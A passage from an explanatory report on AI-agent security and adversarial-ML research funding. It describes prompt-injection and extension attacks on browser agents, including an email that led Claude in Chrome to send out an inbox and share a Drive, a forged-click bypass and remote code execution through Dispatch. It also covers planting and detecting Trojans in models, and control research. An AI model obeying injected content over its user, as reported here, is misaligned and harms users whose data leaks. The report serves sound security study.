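| ChatGPT plugins, March 2023 | People on a waiting list | None | OpenAI's browsing plugin could only fetch pages |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers | 11.2% of test attacks with safeguards | Permission for each site, approval of risky actions, blocked types of site |
| ChatGPT Atlas, October 2025 | All Mac users; agent for paying customers | None in the announcement | No access to the computer's files, a mode without the user's logins, supervision on sensitive sites |

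Logged-out mode is the strongest of these limits in Atlas. An agent that isn't signed in to the user's email can't leak it, even if a web page fools the model. But it can't answer that email either, so users have to give up this protection for the tasks that make an agent most useful.

In December 2025 Google described a design for agents in Chrome in which a second model checks each planned action against the user's request. The second model doesn't see the web page, so instructions planted there can't reach it directly. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at unusual risk, such as executives, and said most users didn't need it. The setting disables some features and limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, which is meant to keep attackers from extracting data through browsing.

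Anthropic widened its trial as its test results improved. In November 2025, it offered the extension to all subscribers on its most expensive plan. It reported that about 1% of attacks by an adaptive attacker succeeded against its newest model, and said that even this rate was a meaningful risk. A year after the pilot began, GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reported that the extension was generally available on every paid plan, with built-in defences against prompt injection.

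### The attacks of July 2026 and after

By 2026, researchers had found a way to bypass the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four attacks on AI agents that separate teams published within about ten days in July. In one, the firm Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read the user's email, documents and calendar.

Claude's extension had nine built-in tasks that started when the user clicked. It didn't check whether a person had clicked, so another extension could forge a click with six lines of code. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high, and as critical for people who had turned on "Act without asking", a mode in which Claude would read data without alerting them.

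Anthropic's published injection rates did not measure this risk. Claude could resist every malicious email and still obey the forged click, because the software around it had presented the click as the user's. The bug framing fits well here, since a programmer can make the extension check where a click came from. The flaw is also a classic confused deputy, and it shows how much the design framing depends on ordinary code being correct.

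Ordinary bugs can also go unfixed. Udinmwen (2026), in *Claude's AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions*, reported that a bypass still worked after Anthropic had been warned several times. The general release followed less than six weeks later.

Adversa AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, lists the other July attacks in a newsletter. They involved ChatGPT's connections to outside services, false information planted in an agent's memory, and browser extensions. Constantin sees the same flaw in all four July attacks. That is fair if the flaw is that an agent with broad access obeyed someone other than its user. But that description is less helpful to an engineer, because checking a click and protecting an agent's memory are different tasks.

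The security firm Zenity tested the safeguards against prompt injection more directly in demonstrations of a technique it calls PleaseFix. According to Notebookcheck, a user only had to ask Claude in Chrome to summarize an inbox that contained one prepared email. Claude then sent the attacker the contents of the inbox and shared the user's entire Google Drive, and the attacker could take over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts. The attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting.

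PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* adds that a comment on social media redirected the agent in ChatGPT Atlas. It also reports that Zenity began informing the affected companies in late 2025 and early 2026, so some of the products may be better defended now than when they were tested.

These demonstrations show that approval does not reliably keep the user in control. They don't give a success rate, so they can't show whether Anthropic's low figures were wrong. An attack that works in 0.5% of attempts can still produce a convincing video. Zenity, like Manifold and the other firms here, also sells protection for AI systems and benefits when people worry about them. But the user in the Claude demonstration made an ordinary request, and the agent had access to so many accounts that a single successful attack would be a disaster.

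Browser extensions remained a problem after the general release. In September, The Hacker News reported that a single extension could hijack AI features in five products, including Claude (*One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon*, 2026). Some demonstrations accessed the user's files or the computer's sensors.

In November Gal Weizman of the security firm Forever described a more serious case in *ThisBash Escape*. A feature called Claude Dispatch let people send tasks from a phone or browser to an agent that runs commands on their computer. Any extension able to control Claude's website could use Dispatch to run its own code on that computer, even if the extension was installed on a different one. An employee who used a personal Claude account on a work laptop could therefore expose the laptop through a bad extension on a home computer.

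Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, which removes that route. Weizman objects that other Claude features also let a website direct an agent on the user's computer, so the design that made the attack possible remains. Anthropic may also be retiring Dispatch for reasons other than the flaw.

### Security concerns and commercial pressure

A company's view of prompt injection doesn't predict how widely it will release a product. OpenAI and Anthropic both said publicly that the problem was unsolved. Anthropic offered its browser agent to 1,000 people in August 2025, and two months later OpenAI offered one to every paying customer with a Mac. Perplexity, a smaller rival, had released its Comet browser in July, so both companies had reason to hurry.

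The framings had a clearer influence on what the products could do. A company that expected to fix prompt injection soon would have little reason to build a browsing mode without logins or to restrict an agent to stored pages. Both measures follow from the design framing. Anthropic's gradual release fits the statistical framing better, because the company reported a falling error rate as it admitted more people. But it never announced what rate would be low enough to expand access, so outsiders can't tell whether it used the rate to decide when to admit more people.

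Commercial pressure can also produce safeguards. Business customers ask about security before they buy, and OpenAI offered Lockdown Mode to organisations first. A limit on a product is therefore weak evidence that its maker put safety ahead of sales. The evidence would be stronger if a company gave up revenue because of the flaw while its competitors went ahead. Anthropic's pilot comes closest, since most of its paying customers had to wait months for a product that rivals were already offering. But a small trial is also a normal way to find out whether a product works.

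Buyers have different incentives from makers. In December 2025 the research company Gartner advised organisations to block all AI browsers for now. Its analysts worried that web pages would hijack the browsers' AI agents, and that the browsers would send confidential information to their makers' servers. They also expected employees to have an agent complete their compulsory security training. Gartner doesn't sell a browser, so competition between browser makers is unlikely to explain its advice, though a firm that advises security chiefs has its own reasons to be cautious. The advice also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of prompt injection, because a perfectly robust model would have removed only one of the three concerns.

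In March 2025 Apple postponed a version of Siri that would have used people's personal information and acted for them in several apps. Willison had a hunch that prompt injection was partly responsible, because the new Siri would have combined private data with the power to act on it. Apple didn't mention prompt injection in its explanations. It said at the time that the work was taking longer than it had expected, and its software chief, Craig Federighi, later said that the first design hadn't reached the quality customers expected.

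## Research funding and research priorities, from 2018

Much of the research on adversarial flaws depends on money from governments and philanthropists. From 2018, several of these funders started programmes on the subject. The early programmes mostly funded work on making models harder to fool. After 2022, funders focused more on attacking and testing complete systems.

### The first large programmes

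In October 2018 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began funding the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, which Patrick McDaniel led from Pennsylvania State University with teams at five other universities. Penn State put the grant at nearly $10 million, and NSF records list the university's own share as $2,954,421 over five years. The award abstract, *End-to-End Trustworthiness of Machine-Learning Systems*, describes the aim as understanding "the risks inherent to machine learning" and finding ways to manage and mitigate them, which is close to the statistical framing. The Center's list of challenges included adaptive attackers who sidestep defences and a lack of strong provable guarantees.

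From August 2018 to July 2021, the same NSF programme also funded a project involving Columbia University on "testing, verifying and debugging AI systems", according to CPS-VO's *Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Network Based AI*. This description uses the language of the bug framing, but NSF abstracts usually draw on what applicants write, so it is better evidence of the applicants' views than of the agency's.

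The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in February 2019. DARPA (2019) called the problem an "acute safety challenge" and gave the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car reads as a 45 mph speed limit. In its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA planned 48 months of work on a theory of why models are vulnerable, general defences, and a shared system for testing them. It excluded research on particular attacks only. It acknowledged that the field seemed increasingly pessimistic and that recent theory suggested attacks on deep networks were inevitable.

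DARPA measured success with two ratios:

recovery = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement = (M − P) / (B − P)

N is a model's accuracy without an attack, and P is its accuracy under attack without a defence. M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence, and B is its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, such as the adversarial training that Mądry's group had developed. For images, the final targets were a recovery above 0.95 and an improvement above 3.

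The earlier results on small colour photographs show how ambitious these targets were. Accuracy was 95.2% without an attack (N), 45.8% under attack with the existing defence (B) and close to zero under attack with no defence (P). A recovery of 0.95 would therefore require about 90% accuracy under attack, and even a perfect defence would improve on the existing one by a factor of only about 2.1. An improvement of 3 is possible only where the existing defence recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy. The final target for sound and video was 100, which is possible only where the existing defence recovers less than 1%. DARPA had repeated the theorists' warning that attacks were inevitable, but it set its targets on the assumption that researchers could remove nearly all of the damage.

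GARD paid for better models and for ways to test them. DARPA wanted realistic scenarios, with at least one physical-world test in each phase. But participants could use only published attacks, and DARPA ruled out attacks on military systems and "generic cybersecurity of ML systems". These limits excluded much of what the design framing recommends. GARD did borrow a habit from security. Its manager, quoted by MeriTalk, pointed to cryptography as a field that had improved by letting people attack its work.

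In May 2019 the U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* invited proposals for a programme run with IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. A Trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model, often by tampering with its training data. For example, an attacker might add a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, labelled as speed limit signs. The trained model recognises ordinary stop signs, but the attacker can make a car that uses the model ignore a stop sign by putting a yellow sticky note on the sign.

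IARPA thought the obvious precaution, protecting the training data, was impractical because developers use enormous public datasets and adapt models that strangers have published. It therefore paid for software that inspects a finished model and estimates the probability that it contains a Trojan. In the first round, researchers would receive about 1,000 example models, and their software would then have 24 hours to judge 100 hidden ones. This fits the bug framing because the Trojan is a defect in a particular model, and the buyer wants to find it before using the model. Developing new attacks was outside the scope of this programme too.

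Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, supported similar research because it expected the work to help make future AI safe. Its grants included seven that each ran for three years:

| Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry, MIT | $1,430,000 |
| Ludwig Schmidt, University of Washington | $730,000 |
| Aditi Raghunathan, Carnegie Mellon University | $343,235 |
| Dimitris Tsipras, Stanford University | $330,792 |
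| David Wagner, UC Berkeley | $330,000 |
| Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon University | $330,000 |
| Cihang Xie, UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 |

These grants total about $3.76 million for research on making models robust. Several recipients, including Mądry, Tsipras and Wagner, wrote papers described earlier. By comparison, Open Philanthropy gave the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning $150,000 for work led by Gary McGraw, which included an architectural risk analysis. Such an analysis looks for weaknesses in how a whole system fits together, so it belongs to the design framing. The comparison is rough because Open Philanthropy made other grants in this area.

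### What researchers thought their work was for

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, required authors to describe the broader impact of their work. In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) used these statements to study researchers' values. Of 1,918 accepted papers, 91 dealt with attacks that interfere with how models work, or with defences against such attacks, and 88 of those had a statement.

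In 62 of the 88 statements, the researchers treated robustness as good whatever the model was used for, and in 11 they clearly did not. They described attackers as bad and defenders as good in 38 statements, rejected this view in eight, and took no clear position in 42. Those who named an application mostly mentioned self-driving cars or health care.

Albert and colleagues also recorded the papers' funding sources. Of the 91 papers, 60 had non-military government funding, 32 had military funding and 28 had industry funding, and many had more than one source. The group didn't report whether researchers with military funding held different views from the rest, so these figures can't show that funding influenced what researchers thought. The statements are also weak evidence of personal values, because researchers wrote them to satisfy a new rule and 58 of the 88 mainly restated the paper's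 conclusions. Researchers who have spent months making a classifier robust are likely to describe robustness as a benefit.

In its GARD announcement, DARPA wrote, "We must ensure ML is safe and incapable of being deceived". Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) questioned that aim in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*. They asked whom ML should be safe from and who would be deceiving it, since a face-recognition system can't tell a bank robber in a mask from a protester in one.

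Albert, Penney and colleagues described a government that uses face recognition against a peaceful protest. The protesters wear masks, so the government adopts software that works on covered faces. They switch to clothing designed to fool the software, and the government uses a published robustness toolkit to counter it. When the protesters try specially made glasses, the government identifies them by their irises or the way they walk. The researchers wanted companies to refuse to strengthen systems for customers likely to use them to violate human rights.

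Their objection applies to more than robust models, because a government could also protect a surveillance system by limiting who can probe it, the approach recommended under the design framing. None of the three framings helps anyone decide whether a system deserves protection.

### A week at Dagstuhl

Funders and organisers also tried to bring security and machine learning researchers together. Open Philanthropy paid $6,771 towards a NeurIPS workshop called "Machine Learning and Computer Security". In July 2022, 24 researchers met for five days at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. The organisers included Battista Biggio and Pavel Laskov, who had worked on evading malware detectors, and Nicholas Carlini, who had broken many defences for image classifiers. Participants from Facebook and NortonLifeLock brought experience of real attacks.

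*Security of Machine Learning* (Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, 2022) describes how one working group tried to explain why research had so little effect on practice. The group thought there were too many papers on attacking computer vision and too few on fields that might attract more criminals, such as finance. It blamed the habit of testing on standard datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR, which are very different from the systems that companies use.

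The group suggested that researchers keep using these collections because real products are hard to test. Getting permission can take months and require a confidentiality agreement, while testing without permission may cause legal trouble. The company may also update the product before the experiment ends.

Even a successful attack on a real product may do little for a researcher's career. Once the company repairs the flaw, nobody else can reproduce the attack or try to improve on it, so later papers have little reason to cite it. A patch is a success under the bug framing, but it can make the research less valuable to the researcher. The group's evidence for this was thin, because it listed four papers on such attacks, each with fewer than 60 citations, but did not compare them with similar papers on standard collections.

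Giovanni Apruzzese, one of the participants, described another incentive. Leading security conferences had rejected one of his papers four times, and each time a reviewer complained that details of the data were missing, although they were in the appendix. Apruzzese argued that reviewers accept much thinner descriptions of datasets they already know. This is one researcher's experience, but it suggests why someone who wants to publish quickly might choose a familiar image dataset.

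A different working group discussed how to measure the effort an attack takes. Researchers usually asked whether an attacker with full access to a model could succeed, while companies often need to know how hard it would be for an outsider. The group agreed that no measure suits every case, but that the typical number of queries an attacker sends to the model would be useful in most. It also asked whether small changes, such as adding random noise to the model, might make outside attacks almost impossible even if an attacker with full access could still succeed.

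Counting queries would bring machine learning closer to the security view that a defence should make attacks take too many resources, but it does not measure the human effort that decided the phishing contest described earlier.

The seminar's clearest recommendation on practice was that researchers and practitioners should work together more closely. It did not produce a shared theory of adversarial flaws.

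### More money for attacks and tests

IARPA extended TrojAI in 2022 to cover repairing models as well as inspecting them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main ways to find a Trojan. Software can look for unusual patterns in a model's internal numbers, which is fast but works less well on large models. It can also work backwards to find the input that triggers the hidden behaviour, which takes more computation but generally did better in the programme's contests.

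The results made it harder to treat a Trojan as a removable defect. Ordinary models sometimes had weaknesses that behaved like Trojans but that nobody had planted. For example, a model might learn to recognise cows partly by the grass around them, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut. Repairs reduced the threat, but nobody could be certain that a repair had removed a Trojan completely. Reese and colleagues called large language models an unsolved security challenge and recommended several layers of protection, including filters and monitoring while a model is in use. This recommendation is closer to the design framing than the original call was.

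The contests also show that a benchmark can overstate how well detectors work. In one round on language models, the testers included only Trojans that worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams' detectors separated tampered models from clean ones perfectly. On 12 models with less reliable Trojans, the same detectors gave mixed results, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Twelve is a small sample, and detectors in an earlier round lost little accuracy in a similar test. But a less reliable Trojan may still be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger many times.

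In AFCEA's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, TrojAI's manager said that the programme was affecting related science before it had finished. Reese and colleagues say that its datasets helped researchers around the world, but that fewer of them took part than hoped. Philanthropic funding for this line of work was much smaller. Longterm Wiki's *ETH Zurich Foundation (USA)* records $25,000 from Open Philanthropy in November 2023 for a Trojan detection competition.

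GARD had barred participants from developing attacks and had left conventional cybersecurity to others. In March 2025 DARPA reversed some of these exclusions. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) invited researchers to build tools for a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The team would test military ground vehicles and drones that use AI. SABER funds the development of attacks and covers the whole route by which a model receives data and updates.

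DARPA said that earlier studies had usually given the attacker full access to a model and precise control over its inputs. In its view, these studies showed at most how much damage an attack could do, and it was still unknown whether real attacks would come close. SABER's red team would therefore start without passwords or a copy of the model.

Open Philanthropy also changed its emphasis. Most of its earlier robustness grants had gone to people studying small changes to inputs, but by 2025 its main worry was that an AI agent might pursue goals nobody had given it. That year, its *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million for work in 21 areas, with adversarial machine learning as the first group. One team would try to make an AI system follow a safety rule very reliably, and another would look for inputs that made it break the rule. An attacker might supply these inputs, but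 Open Philanthropy was especially interested in ones that could arise in ordinary use.

Open Philanthropy wrote that adversarial training had failed to produce agents that reliably avoid misaligned goals, and it listed alternatives to that training among its favourite topics. It also favoured tests of "control", or measures that constrain and monitor AI systems in case they are untrustworthy. Its call for proposals funded work on attacks, better models and better system design.

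Governments and companies were also paying for tests by then. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body to which Open Philanthropy referred applicants, offered grants for systemic AI safety and a bounty for new ways to evaluate models. Companies paid for successful attacks through the bug bounties and jailbreak contests described earlier. These contests produce working attacks, but the company must still decide whether to retrain the model or limit what it can do.

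| Programme | Problem as the funder described it | What it mainly paid for |
|---|---|---|
| NSF's Center, 2018 | Risks inherent to machine learning | Theory, measurement and defences |
| GARD, 2019 | Inputs designed to deceive a model | Better models |
| TrojAI, 2019 | Hidden tampering in models from outside | Inspection, and later repair |
| SABER, 2025 | Unknown risk to AI in battlefield conditions | Attacks on complete systems |
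| Open Philanthropy's call, 2025 | Agents with goals nobody gave them | Attacks, better models and controls |

### Did a framing win the money?

A call for proposals shows how a funder described the problem, but not whether reviewers preferred projects that framed it a certain way. Rejected applications and reviewers' scores could provide evidence of that, but funders seldom publish them. The sums are also hard to compare, in part because some calls, such as DARPA's for GARD, left the size of awards open.

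These programmes probably did not create the field's priorities, because research on defending classifiers against small changes to their inputs was already well under way by 2018. NSF's Center started late that year, and GARD's call followed in 2019. In that call, DARPA took both its standard for comparison and its pessimism from published research, but the failure of so many defences could equally have led it to pay for safer systems around the models.

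Military need explains much of the research funding without any theory of adversarial flaws. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. An enemy could train it to classify anyone wearing a certain patch as a civilian. An intelligence agency would want to detect this tampering whether it considered the flaw a bug, a statistical error or a failure of design.

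Publication incentives could explain the focus on small images even if funders had no preference. DARPA discouraged this focus through GARD, which required larger images and work on sound or video. In the review of 88 security papers from 2019 to 2021, most still used images, but GARD had only recently begun, so this is weak evidence about its effect.

Funders also back people they trust. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $100,000 for security research by Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr, calling the gift "a small nudge" to the field. It publicly explained that it considered Tramèr a very strong student and expected work on the worst-case behaviour of models to matter for AI safety.

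The contrast between GARD and SABER is the best evidence that a change in thinking redirected funding. DARPA excluded new attacks and conventional security from GARD, then paid for both under SABER, and gave unrealistic assumptions in earlier research as a reason. But it also wrote that recent conflicts had shown the value of AI on the battlefield, and that known flaws might make the military reluctant to adopt it. Both would have been reasons to test AI equipment even if nobody had criticised the earlier research.
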